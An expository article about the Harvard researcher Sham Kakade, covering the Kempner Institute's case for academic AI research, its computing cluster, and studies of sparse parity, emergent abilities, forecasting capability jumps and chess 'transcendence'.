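# Sham Kakade on emergence, learning theory and the scientific study of AI

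## 2021 onward: Kakade's case for studying AI at a university

Sham Kakade is a professor of computer science and statistics at Harvard University who works on the mathematics of machine learning, in which programs learn from data. In *Sham M. Kakade Bio*, he reports working on quantum computing as an undergraduate at Caltech and earning a doctorate in computational neuroscience at University College London. His doctoral thesis helped lay the statistical foundations of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He then held posts at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, among other places. In early 2022 he joined Harvard to direct the new Kempner Institute for the Study of Natural and Artificial Intelligence with the neurobiologist Bernardo Sabatini. The institute's staff profile, *Sham Kakade*, also credits him with pioneering analyses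 of methods for training neural networks.

Large AI models sometimes gain an ability abruptly, and researchers cannot reliably predict when this will happen. Much of Kakade's work since 2021 bears on why it happens and whether very small models can explain it. He has said little about this in public outside technical papers. The fullest statement of his general views is a joint interview with Sabatini in the Harvard Gazette, the university's news outlet, in December 2021. Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) has the whole exchange on its page *New University-wide institute to integrate natural, artificial intelligence*. The other sources are a magazine interview from the same month, some remarks at the institute's opening in 2022, short descriptions of his research, and a few sentences in Lang's *Kempner Institute Co-Director’s ICML Plenary Showcases Broad Science-of-Pretraining Effort* (2026),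 an article about a conference talk. Nearly everything else with his name on it is a co-written paper, whose conclusions belong to the group. He does not appear to have made any public statement about catastrophic risk from AI.

### Weights, loss and sudden abilities

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that turns an input, such as a stretch of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The arithmetic contains adjustable numbers called weights, and a large language model (a network that produces text) has billions of them. In training, a program starts with random weights and adjusts them little by little to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. For a language model, the usual loss on a single word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The loss is 0 if the model was certain of the right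 word, about 0.69 if p was one half, and about 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. The model's overall loss is the average over a great deal of text.

The basic method for lowering it is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step the program draws a random batch B of examples and calculates the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the average loss on that batch fastest. Then it moves the weights w a short way in the opposite direction:

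w ← w − η ∇L_B(w)

Here L_B is the loss on the batch, and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. The method is called "stochastic" because the batch is random, so each step points only roughly in the right direction. Companies mostly use refinements of this rule that follow the same principle.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Shorter stages afterwards teach it to follow instructions or answer questions. Because pretraining a large model costs so much, developers want to know the result before they pay for it, and for this they use scaling laws: fitted formulas that predict loss from model size, data and computing power. A common form is

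L ≈ E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and E, A, B, a and b are constants. Researchers train many small models, fit the constants to the losses they observe, and read off a prediction for a model too expensive to try. The computing power needed grows roughly with N times D, so the same formula also gives advice on how to divide a budget between a bigger model and more text. Kempner Institute's *Annual Report* (2025) mentions one weakness, which is that such laws typically apply only to a fixed dataset.

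Another weakness, more important for Kakade's subject, is that loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a developer can learn little from its smooth fall about whether a model can do a particular task. A model might fail at nearly every long multiplication at one size and succeed at most of them at the next, while the loss falls slightly, as the formula predicted. Emergence is the abrupt, rather than gradual, appearance of an ability as a model grows or trains longer. One way to study it is to use a toy model, a learning problem small enough to analyse fully, in the hope of learning something about large systems. Whether that hope is reasonable is a scientific question, but it also matters practically to universities, since most can afford to study only small problems.

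### The argument of December 2021

The Gazette interviewed Kakade because Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg had pledged $500 million for the Kempner Institute, with ten new faculty posts and a good deal of computing equipment. In the interview, a year before ChatGPT's release, he said it was "pretty stunning" that language models didn't produce complete gibberish and sometimes produced rich human language. He hoped for better question-answering.

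Asked what the institute was for, Kakade began by saying that universities are good at putting out ideas and companies are good at turning ideas into reality. Companies do exciting research, he said, but they have different objectives and so produce a very different range of ideas. This gives universities a reason to use big machines themselves, because an idea that serves no product may get no attention at a company, even if it would explain a lot.

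Learning algorithms need so much data that, increasingly, only the largest industrial labs could afford to do some of this research. Kakade thought it important that academics be involved "to ask purely scientific questions". But professors depend on grants, which seldom cover large-scale computing, and each laboratory tends to pursue its own ideas separately. The gift was meant to address both problems by paying for the institute's own computers and for professional engineers, who could build and maintain large systems and teach students to do the same. With these resources, Kakade said, researchers could ask the types of questions that companies ask, "but from a very different perspective".

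The argument assumes that different objectives lead to different research, and that an institute of this size can get close enough to the companies for its results to be relevant to their systems. Kakade was fairly careful about the second assumption. He granted that the institute might not match the biggest companies, and claimed only that it could work on the types of problems they work on, such as large language models. He called this position "a bit of a sweet spot". He didn't support the first assumption with an example of a question that a company would neglect and a university would take up. The institute had not yet defined its research programme. In the other interview of that month, Harvard Magazine's *Chan Zuckerberg Commits $500 Million to Harvard Neuroscience and AI Institute*, the two directors said they would first assemble a community of scientists and then define ten grand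 challenges in the field of intelligence.

When asked about the technology's uses, Kakade brought up its hazards. He said that people should be aware of the pitfalls as systems improve, and that the institute would concentrate on scientific knowledge and leave the direct deployment of new technology to others. It would work "within ethical frameworks" and connect with scholars and policymakers, because the ethical concerns that people inside and outside the field had raised needed a broader context. He did not say which pitfalls he had in mind or how he would weigh a gain in capability against a danger.

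That would be useful to know, because the institute has always aimed to do more than explain. When it opened in September 2022, Kakade told the audience that "we are witnessing a new phase of scientific discovery" (Harvard Gazette, *Breaking barriers to get to breakthroughs*, 2022). According to Harvard Magazine's *Human and Machine Intelligence* (2022), he and Sabatini set near-term goals that included overcoming the hurdles to artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that learn as humans do and carry knowledge from one domain to another. Kakade's summary of his research also starts with the capabilities needed to develop artificial general intelligence, then lists three interests: complete training pipelines for large models; the mathematical principles of large-scale learning, including emergent capabilities and scaling laws; and agents that reason, plan and learn from interaction.

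The leading AI companies could agree with most of that, so the contrast with industry must lie at least partly in which questions researchers stop to ask, and perhaps in what they do with the answers. Jonathan Frankle, a Kempner affiliate who helped plan its computing cluster, emphasized what they do with the answers when Kempner Institute (2023) announced an expansion, saying that academia can push the frontier in an open and curiosity-driven way. Openness hardly figures in what Kakade said in 2021, but it has since become one of the better arguments for his position. In *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), four leaders of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) complained that Google DeepMind had stopped publishing technical details of its leading models and had introduced six-month embargoes on papers, and that other companies increasingly preferred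 blog posts to peer-reviewed publication. If companies keep what they learn to themselves, a university that rediscovers and publishes it has done something useful, even when its ideas are no different.

### What the institute could train

The Kempner Institute runs a cluster, a set of linked computers, built from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once. In 2021, Sabatini expected to both buy GPUs and rent cloud services. Harvard MCB's *Venki Murthy Discusses the Kempner Institute’s AI Mission* describes the decision to build a cluster instead of relying on cloud companies as an early bet that turned out well. Kempner Institute's *Timeline* (2026) dates the first machine, with 144 of Nvidia's A100 chips, to February 2023. That autumn the institute bought 384 of the newer H100s, each nearly three times as fast as an A100. In March 2026 it announced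 another 616 GPUs, for a total of 1,144.

The institute has described this capacity in terms of Llama, a family of language models whose weights Meta, Facebook's parent company, releases for free. The original 144 chips could train the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights in about six weeks. With the H100s added, the institute expected to do it in less than a week, or to train the version with 70 billion weights in two and a half months. These numbers are consistent, since the purchase raised capacity about ninefold and training a model with ten times the weights on the same text takes about ten times the computation. A year later John (2024), in *Kempner Institute's AI Cluster Named One of the World's Fastest 'Green' Supercomputers*, gave about a week and about two months for the corresponding Llama 3.1 models. Those figures look optimistic, because Meta trained Llama 3.1 on several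 times as much text as Llama 2. They probably assume a shorter training run than Meta's own.

The institute has advertised a peak of 1.79 exaFLOPS, or 1.79 billion billion operations per second, for the 2026 machine. Most of the apparent hundredfold gain over the 16.29 petaflops of 2024 comes from a change in how speed was reported. The 2024 figure is a measured speed on a standard linear algebra test, for the H100s only, while Kempner Institute's *Kempner AI Cluster* labels the 2026 figure a theoretical peak in a low-precision number format. The number of GPUs roughly doubled, which in practice changed the scheduling. Elise Porter, the institute's executive director, explained in John's *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard* (2026) that most universities would have to stop all other work for months to run one large project, whereas a Kempner team could now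 use nearly 400 of the newest H200 chips while everyone else carried on.

By academic standards this is a lot, though other universities have more. The University of Texas passed 5,000 GPUs in 2025, including more than 1,000 for its centre for generative AI, according to UT Austin's *UT Eclipses 5000 GPUs to Increase Dominance in Open Source AI* (2025). Both universities' totals are small compared with a large company's. Duffy's *‘Hyped Just About Right’*, a 2024 article in Harvard's student newspaper, the Crimson, compares the institute's order of nearly 400 H100s with Meta's announcement in January of that year that it would buy 350,000. At the going price of around $30,000 each, the institute's order would cost about $12 million and Meta's more than $10 billion. Even the 1,144 chips of 2026 equal only about a third of one per cent of Meta's 2024 order, and companies have kept buying since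 then.

The rising cost of training models weakens Kakade's 2021 argument more than any count of chips does. The gift is spread over 15 years, or about $33 million a year. Duffy put the cost of producing the largest models in 2021 at a few million dollars, so one year of the institute's money would have paid for several of them. By 2024, Duffy estimated, a frontier model might cost more than $1 billion, and the entire gift would have covered half of one. Kakade's claim that the institute could work on the same types of problems as the companies could be taken literally in 2021, but by 2024 it had to be read more loosely.

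### Whether small experiments are enough

Universities' share of large-scale machine learning had been falling for years. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, examined 650 notable machine learning models and picked out those in the top quarter for computing power relative to others of their time. Academic laboratories built around 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2022, companies working alone built around 81%. Of 23 models with over a billion weights released that year, companies alone produced 16 and universities alone produced one. The data record the decline Kakade was arguing against, but they stop before the Kempner cluster existed, so they cannot show whether institutes of its kind have slowed it.

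The paper also found that, across 25 subfields between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in words like "GPU" or "large-scale" in abstracts was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers from purely academic teams, and a 2.76% fall in language modelling. Word counts are a crude measure of computing, and the correlation doesn't show how much of the shift came from hardware and how much from salaries. Duffy reports that the computer scientist Yaron Singer left Harvard to work on a start-up in 2023 and that Boaz Barak, a member of the institute's steering committee, went on leave to OpenAI in 2024. The list of past members in Kakade's *Sham M. Kakade Group* includes several people now at Google, one at OpenAI and one who took a fellowship in AI safety policy. The institute promised to train the next generation of leaders, and it may be training them largely for companies.

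Besiroglu and colleagues partly support Kakade's account of what causes the divide. They cite a lack of engineering expertise as well as money, because running a large cluster takes specialized skills that doctoral students working alone or in small teams seldom have. In 2025 the Stanford leaders similarly said that universities lack the computing power, the data and the right balance of researchers and software engineers. Kakade had insisted in 2021 that the gift was more than money for computation, and the institute later hired a team of research engineers who help scientists move their code onto the cluster and keep their results reproducible.

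Porter, speaking for the institute, has answered the problem of scale in two ways that are somewhat in tension. In *Harvard's Kempner Institute Expands Academic Computing Cluster, Adds Nearly 400 GPUs* (Martinez and Mezitis, 2023), she justified the H100s by saying that some projects were possible only with the level of technology available in industry. About six months later, in Duffy's article, she said that industry was "a different ecosystem" with different problems, and that the institute looked for a "sweet spot" of questions whose answers are meaningful but which researchers can test without a billion-dollar cluster. Kakade had used the same phrase in 2021 to describe the size of an institute big enough to work on what companies work on. Porter applied it to the choice of questions, which is a more defensible position because it does not depend on keeping up with companies.

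The argument depends on small experiments being informative about large models. Porter's example was research on scaling laws, which might take tens or hundreds of GPUs and whose results might inform how companies build their largest models. She pointed out that companies themselves need proof of concept before they spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a single run. The institute has done research of this kind. One study, led by the Kempner fellow David Brandfonbrener and included in the institute's 2025 report, addressed the weakness of scaling laws that hold for only one dataset. It found that losses on different datasets follow a simple mathematical relation, so a developer can carry a prediction from, say, computer code over to ordinary prose without fitting everything again. The results on forecasting pretraining that Kakade presented in 2026 are similar, and Lang says the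 researchers tested them on the institute's own cluster. Companies could plausibly use such findings, but Porter named no company that had, and firms that no longer publish their methods are unlikely to say.

Nobody can scrutinise the most influential models by studying different, much smaller ones, and Besiroglu and colleagues worry that universities will play a smaller part in this scrutiny. They recommend giving outsiders access to the companies' systems, along with third-party audits, and they want public computing money to favour research on safety and on how models work inside. A larger cluster at Harvard helps with only some of this. Kakade's case in 2021 was about discovering general principles, and it should be judged on that basis.

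Emergence is harder to study with small models. Scaling laws let researchers extrapolate from them because loss changes smoothly with size. But if an ability is absent below a certain size and present above it, researchers may be unable to predict it from smaller models, and the people with the largest machines will see it first. A university could then contribute only by finding a problem that is small enough to analyze in detail and in which learning makes the same kind of sudden jump.

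## 2022–2023: Parities and the hidden progress behind sudden gains

In July 2022 Kakade and five co-authors published a study of such a problem, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman et al., 2022). They trained neural networks on sparse parity, a task in which a network receives n input bits, each written as +1 or −1, and must find the k bits whose product is the answer. The six authors are listed alphabetically, with Boaz Barak first, and the conclusions are joint. Kakade lists the subject among his own interests.

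"Hidden Progress in Deep Learning" starts from the growing evidence that abilities emerge as datasets, models and training times get larger. Theorists had some accounts of how these resources affect what a model can learn from a given amount of data, but knew far less about how they affect the computational problem of finding good weights. Sparse parity separates the two questions, because a few examples are enough to determine the answer but finding it takes a great deal of computation.

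### A task with no partial credit

Suppose n = 50 and k = 3, and the relevant bits are numbers 4, 17 and 31. If they are +1, −1 and −1, the answer is +1, whatever the other 47 bits are. There are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 possible sets of three. A random example contradicts any given wrong set half the time, so after 25 examples the chance that any wrong set still fits them all is below one in a thousand. In general, the number of examples needed grows only as k log n.

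A nearly right guess looks no better than a bad one. Suppose the true answer is the product of bits 4, 17 and 31, and the guess is the product of bits 4, 17 and 30. When the two are multiplied, bits 4 and 17 each appear twice and cancel, since (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. What remains is bit 30 times bit 31, which is +1 exactly half the time, so the guess has zero correlation with the answer. The same is true of every other wrong set, so testing sets one by one gives a learner no information about which guesses are close.

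There is a shortcut if every answer in the data is correct: Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the bits quickly. It breaks down when some of the answers are wrong, and SGD can't imitate it anyway, because SGD works with averages over many examples. For methods of that sort theorists have proved a minimum amount of work. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, a follow-up with Kakade among its five authors, give a version for neural networks. If

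r · T / (τ² δ) ≤ ½ · C(n, k)

then for at least one choice of the k bits, with probability at least 1 − δ, the first T steps of SGD are statistically independent of the answer. Here r is the number of weights, C(n, k) is the number of candidate sets, and τ is the error in each gradient, which takes roughly 1/τ² examples to achieve. The proof lets an adversary choose the errors, so it is a worst case.

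For n = 50 and k = 3, the right-hand side is only 9,800, which a small network passes within a few steps. The bound matters because it grows quickly with k. There are 230,300 sets when k = 4 and nearly 16 million when k = 6.

### A flat loss and a sudden drop

Barak and his co-authors tried about fifteen designs. Most were networks with one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons. The others were single neurons with unusual response curves and a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They used 10, 20 or 30 input bits, of which two, three or four were relevant. For each combination they ran 25 trials at each of several learning rates, and counted it a success if at least a fifth of the trials at one learning rate reached perfect accuracy. Every combination met this lenient standard within 100,000 steps.

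The loss curves had the shape that people associate with emergence. Loss and accuracy stayed at chance level for a long time, then the loss collapsed and the network was suddenly right every time. The time to the drop grew like n^O(k), or n raised to a power proportional to k. Barak and colleagues describe this as nearly matching the lower bound. The match is only approximate, since the O hides a constant in the exponent, and n^2k is much larger than n^k. But the result was still surprising, because nothing in these networks favoured functions of only a few bits, so they might have needed time exponential in n.

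### How SGD finds the bits

"Hidden Progress in Deep Learning" rejects the explanation that SGD succeeds by luck, wandering at random until it hits on the right bits and the loss falls. The explanation is a natural one because random guessing among the C(n, k) sets would also take about n^k tries, but a small case shows why the paper rejects it.

Let n = 5 and k = 2, so the answer is y = x₁x₂. The network is a single ReLU neuron, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that is positive and 0 otherwise. All five weights start at 1, and the loss is minus the average of y times the output. The neuron outputs 0 when the inputs have a negative sum, so only the 16 of the 32 possible inputs with at least three +1s contribute to the gradient. Each contributes −y·xᵢ to the gradient for weight i.

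For the relevant bit x₁, the product y·x₁ equals x₁x₂x₁ = x₂. Among the 16 active inputs, x₂ is +1 in 11 and −1 in 5, which sums to 6. Dividing by all 32 inputs and reversing the sign gives a gradient of −3/16, and by symmetry the gradient for x₂ is the same. For the irrelevant bit x₃, the product is x₁x₂x₃, which is +1 in 7 of the active inputs and −1 in 9. The sum is −2, so the gradient is +1/16. SGD moves against the gradient, so the relevant weights grow and the others shrink. With a learning rate of 1.6, one step takes the two relevant weights to 1.3 and the other three to 0.9.

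Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. It exists because the neuron, unlike a wrong candidate set, is slightly correlated with many products at once. With equal weights, the neuron takes a majority vote, switching on when most of its inputs are +1. A majority vote of five bits is correlated with each bit, and less so with the product of any three. When k = 2 and n is odd, the gradient on relevant bits is n − 2 times as large as on the others. Both gradients shrink as n grows, and at n = 51 they are about 0.056 and 0.001.

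For larger k, the useful gradient shrinks roughly like n^(−(k−1)/2). The random error in an average over m examples is about 1/√m, so SGD needs around n^(k−1) examples to distinguish the useful gradient from the noise. The need for so many examples, whether in one huge batch or spread over many steps, accounts for the long wait.

The paper also analyses a simplified network that helps explain why the loss doesn't fall gradually in the meantime. The network splits the input into k blocks, each with one relevant bit, computes a weighted sum of each block and multiplies the sums together. The correlation between its output and the answer is the product of the k relevant weights. With k = 3 and all three at 0.1, the correlation is 0.001. The gradient on each relevant weight is the product of the other two, here 0.01, so each weight grows slowly at first and faster as the others grow. If the weights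 follow the gradient continuously from 0.1 to 1, they take more than half of the time just to double to 0.2, when the correlation is still only 0.008. The paper proves that as such a network's blocks get longer, almost all of the training time passes before its error rate falls below 49%, barely better than a coin toss.

This hidden progress is steady change inside the network during training that loss and accuracy do not show. Anyone who knows which bits are relevant can see it by plotting the weights on those bits. For someone who doesn't, Kakade and his coauthors suggest tracking the largest distance that any weight has moved from its starting value. This distance grows during the plateau, and it behaves differently when they train the same network on random answers, where there is nothing to learn.

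The timing of the drops is also evidence against random search. A random searcher is as likely to succeed on the first try as on any later one, so over many runs some should finish very early, but none did. Runs with the same starting weights but different random examples finished at similar times, so the starting weights affected the timing more than the examples did.

### Trading data for width and luck

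The 2022 analysis mostly assumed an endless supply of fresh examples. Edelman and colleagues found that a learner with a fixed dataset can succeed in several ways. The inequality above relates model size, training steps, data and the probability of success, and a learner short of one can make up for it with more of another. For example, running a method many times can make up for its low probability of success.

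Their main theoretical result concerns width, the number of neurons in the hidden layer. Suppose each neuron starts with only s of its n weights switched on. By chance, a few neurons will have all k relevant bits among their s. These neurons have far fewer bits to choose from, so they need around s^(k−1) examples instead of n^(k−1). With n = 50, k = 4 and s = 10, about one neuron in 1,100 has all the relevant bits, and it needs on the order of 1,000 examples instead of 125,000. A wider network has more of these neurons, or "lottery tickets", and training amplifies them.

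Kakade and his co-authors checked this with about 200,000 training runs, on networks of 10 to 100,000 neurons and datasets of 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, with less data and in fewer steps, although classical statistical bounds predict that bigger models will generalize worse. When there was barely enough data, some networks fitted their training examples but did well on new ones only much later, a delay known as grokking. More data sometimes made the results worse, which the theory doesn't explain.

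In this toy problem, a model can gain an ability abruptly as it grows, even though there is no fixed size at which the ability becomes possible. A narrower network might have succeeded with more data or different starting weights. The researchers also tried to show that parity is informative about real problems. On 16 standard classification tasks with data in tables, wide networks with sparse starting weights usually did better than narrow ones, and sometimes beat well-tuned random forests, a popular method based on decision trees. They call these tests preliminary. Tables are also a favourable case because often only a few columns matter, and language is much less like parity.

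### Whether the jumps are real

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, built unpredictability from smaller models into the usual definition of an emergent ability. A common example is adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. (There was no model in between, so "abrupt" here partly means that nobody looked.)

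In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that such jumps can come from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer is ten symbols long and counts as correct only if every symbol is correct. A model that gets each symbol right independently with probability p gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, the score goes from 3% to 11%, 35% and 90%. A metric that gives credit for each symbol would show steady improvement.

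Barak took up the argument that December in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory. He compared the effect to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows smoothly with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises abruptly. He accepted that many abrupt curves become smooth under another metric, and said the parity paper had shown "something similar". Still, he did not think all emergence was a mirage. A long chain of reasoning fails if any step fails, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. And people may not know how to break a task into parts that show smoother progress until they have solved it.

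The similarity with parity is limited. Schaeffer and his colleagues smoothed their curves by scoring the same outputs differently, but the loss in the parity experiments is already a smooth score and still stays flat. Kakade and his colleagues had to look at the weights to see progress.

The parity work is good evidence that progress beneath an abrupt curve can be continuous. It gives much less support to the separate claim that an observer can know beforehand which internal quantity to measure. Plotting the relevant weights requires knowing the solution. Tracking the largest weight movement doesn't, but that measure came from an analysis of this same task, and it shows that a network is learning something without showing what it will be able to do, or when.

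Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object to how the word "emergence" is used. In the study of complex systems, they argue, it means that a system has reorganized so that a shorter description, with fewer variables, predicts its behaviour. Fluid dynamics, for example, describes water without following each molecule. Emergence in this sense need not be sudden. They would reserve the term for language models that perform a task well and have also formed such a compressed representation inside, and they think "learning" covers most other cases. A trained parity network arguably meets their definition, since "multiply these three bits" replaces thousands of weights, but it would also do so if the loss had fallen gradually. Their objection to the vocabulary is fair, but it does not solve the practical problem of unpredicted jumps.

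### Forecasting jumps in language models

Kakade returned to the problem with a different group in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin et al., 2025). They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 random seeds (the numbers that fix the starting weights and the order of the data) at many model sizes. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded. As the models grew, the share of successes rose gradually, while the most common result jumped. Researchers normally train one model per size, so they could see either a sudden jump or a smooth climb, depending on the seed.

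The two clusters remained under a continuous measure based on loss, which counts against the view that metrics explain everything. The result also counts against a fixed threshold, because the minimum size needed for success lay well below the size at which most runs succeeded. The group found the same pattern in Qwen2.5, a family of real language models. They erased the final attention layer and the output layer of the version with half a billion weights, then retrained it from 80 seeds on news text mixed with exam questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, some runs scored near zero and others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The version with 1.5 billion weights never fell into the failing cluster. The failing runs had largely not learned the format of a multiple-choice answer, which is a modest ability. Retraining a damaged model is also only a stand-in for training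 one from scratch.

If this account is right, people can forecast at most the probability of a jump from model size. A company that trains its largest model once sees only one of the possible outcomes.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to connecting parity with language in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied Pythia, a family of public language models with copies saved throughout training, using ten seeds at each of five sizes. Abilities such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at different times for different seeds, and on average earlier in larger models. Each appeared when the model learned a particular attention pattern, which sets how much each earlier word contributes to the next prediction. When the researchers copied the patterns from just after a jump into the saved model from just before it,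 they recovered most of the missing ability.

They then trained a small transformer to output 16 bits, each the parity of three out of 16 input bits. The loss fell in steps, one output bit at a time, with plateaus between. When they gave the network the correct attention pattern, it learned smoothly and almost at once, so the bottleneck was finding the relevant inputs, as it had been in 2022. It is less clear whether hidden progress preceded each drop. The attention patterns they tracked sharpened just as the loss fell, which gave no early warning. The weights may have been changing more gradually, but they did not report this. In ordinary text, unlike in parity, a partly right guess about which words matter usually helps, so there is less reason to expect long plateaus.

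Watching scores alone doesn't seem to be enough to predict how a run will continue. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), language models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 tried to forecast the rest of individual runs from their curves so far. Overall they did no better than repeating the last value, and on flat stretches they predicted gains that never came. The runs were a mix, so the result applies only loosely to pretraining.

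Forecasts based on a network's internals have worked better. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) studied induction, the ability to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. Researchers already knew that induction depends on one of the network's attention heads looking at the previous word. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their seeds and recorded when this head formed in each. The timing predicted the order in which the models acquired induction almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.977, and gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the run. A rule based on loss ranked the models equally well but gave 50 steps' warning, by which time the jump was under way. Howe then froze the forecasting rule and applied it to new models. The predicted interval contained the jump in all 10 runs with a wider network and in 9 of 10 with a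 different artificial language.

This method uses hidden progress to make a forecast, and Howe cites the parity paper as a forerunner. But it worked because earlier researchers had analyzed the mechanism behind induction and knew what formed first. Howe also built a language in which the previous-word head is useful for another reason, and trained ten models that could not acquire induction. The simple rule, which relied on the head alone, gave a false alarm on all ten. Requiring an early trace of the ability as well as the head removed the false alarms, but this too depended on understanding the mechanism. Howe limits the claim to small models and to abilities whose precursors are already known.

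## 2024–2025: Chess and how a model can outperform its teachers

The networks in the parity experiments learned from examples with only correct answers, but a language model learns from text that people wrote, and pretraining trains it to predict their mistakes along with everything else. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked in *Transcendence* whether such a model can outperform all the people it imitates, even though imitation would seem to limit it to their level. Kakade is the seventh of the paper's eight authors, and its conclusions are joint.

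They chose chess because its players have ratings, numbers estimated from results against other rated players, so "better than all of them" has a definite meaning. The chess site Lichess also has a public database, with about a billion games from January to October 2023 alone. Researchers can discard every game by players above a chosen level, which nobody can do with ordinary text. Zhang and Malach (2024), in a blog post also called *Transcendence*, say that the idea came from Maia 1, an earlier program that imitated players rated 1100 to 1200 but itself played at about 1500.

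### Why faithful copying is not enough

Suppose there are k experts, and expert i gives output y for input x with probability fᵢ(y|x). Each training example comes from an expert picked at random, so the data follow the average of the experts:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

A reward r(x, y) measures how good an output is, and R(f) is the average reward from following f on the test inputs. Transcendence means that the trained model f̂ outperforms every expert whose behaviour it learned to imitate:

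R(f̂) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

The theory assumes unlimited data and a model that can fit any function. The loss is then lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so f̂ = f̄.

The first theorem is that a model cannot outperform the best expert if it imitates the experts perfectly and samples outputs with the probabilities it learned. Its reward, R(f̄), is the average of the experts' rewards, which cannot exceed the highest of them.

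Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable output, can solve this problem. A temperature τ usually replaces each probability p with p^(1/τ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as τ approaches 0 the model gets closer to always picking its most probable output. The second theorem shows that if always picking the most probable output would beat the best expert, then every sufficiently low temperature does too.

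Two players face a position with one good move and two tempting blunders, B and C. Each finds the good move 40% of the time; otherwise the first plays B and the second plays C. The pooled probabilities are 0.4 for the good move and 0.3 for each blunder. Sampling at temperature 0.1 raises each probability to the tenth power, and since (0.4/0.3)¹⁰ is about 17.8, the model plays the good move with probability 17.8/19.8, or about 90%. If both players choose B when they miss the good move, the pooled probabilities are 0.4 for the good move and 0.6 for B, and the same calculation makes the model more likely to blunder.

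| Temperature | Good move, different blunders | Good move, same blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 2% |

(The formula printed in the paper applies an exponential to the probabilities themselves, which would give 58% instead of 90%. The theorem holds either way, because it depends only on what happens as the temperature approaches zero.)

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote. The votes are the moves people played, added up over many games. If each of the two players had instead voted once, for a favourite move, the good move would have received no votes.

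They also prove that transcendence is possible in two special cases. In one, a single expert plays a random move some of the time and the best move otherwise, so the best move is still the most common. In the other, each expert plays perfectly in some positions and randomly elsewhere. If one of three experts plays perfectly in a position and the other two choose randomly among 30 legal moves, the best move gets about 36% of the pooled probability and every other move about 2%. Both cases assume that errors are random. Real players often make the same mistakes, so experiments are needed to test whether the theorem's condition holds in practice.

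### Three models and their ratings

Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million weights on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. They gave the models each game only as a string of characters in standard notation, without the board, rules or ratings, and trained them to predict the next character. Training each model took 6 to 12 hours on Nvidia's H100 hardware, well within a university's budget.

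To rate the models, the researchers first rated three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program, by playing them against the Maia programs on Lichess. The levels were rated about 1550, 1840 and 2140. Each model then played 100 games against each level, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of roughly 1500. They outperformed those players only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The 1500 model never clearly outperformed the players in its training data.

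The gain came mostly from a small number of positions. In 100 games by the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model's moves matched Stockfish's first choice 30% of the time, up from 23%. This is consistent with weak players playing reasonably most of the time and occasionally blundering, in different positions from one another.

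The researchers attribute the 1500 model's result to less diverse data. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes scattered mistakes, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. In positions common enough to measure, the variety of moves did fall as the rating limit rose. But those positions were mostly openings and endgames, because nearly every game is unique after about move 15.

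I would not put much weight on this explanation, which rests on three models. All three ended up near 1500, so that may be the limit for a network of this size playing without a board. Low temperature also suppresses the model's own errors, such as illegal moves, as well as those it learned from its teachers, and the ratings don't separate the two effects.

### Fewer errors or new abilities

An obvious objection is that the model gains consistency but no new ideas, since the good move must already be the most common one among the players. Zhang and colleagues agree. They expected people worried about superintelligent AI to cite the paper as evidence of a threat, and replied that it offers no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert, "just denoising of errors". Kakade, who wrote the paper with seven others, comes no closer to discussing such fears in his other papers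 on these questions. Even with this limit, a system that reliably does what people manage only on their good days could be far more capable than any of them.

The theory also leaves out some of the ways a model can outperform its teachers. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways. They invented a network of facts about fictional people and places, gave simulated experts partial and partly false knowledge of it, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. Kakade is not an author, but the group thanks him for conversations that improved the work.

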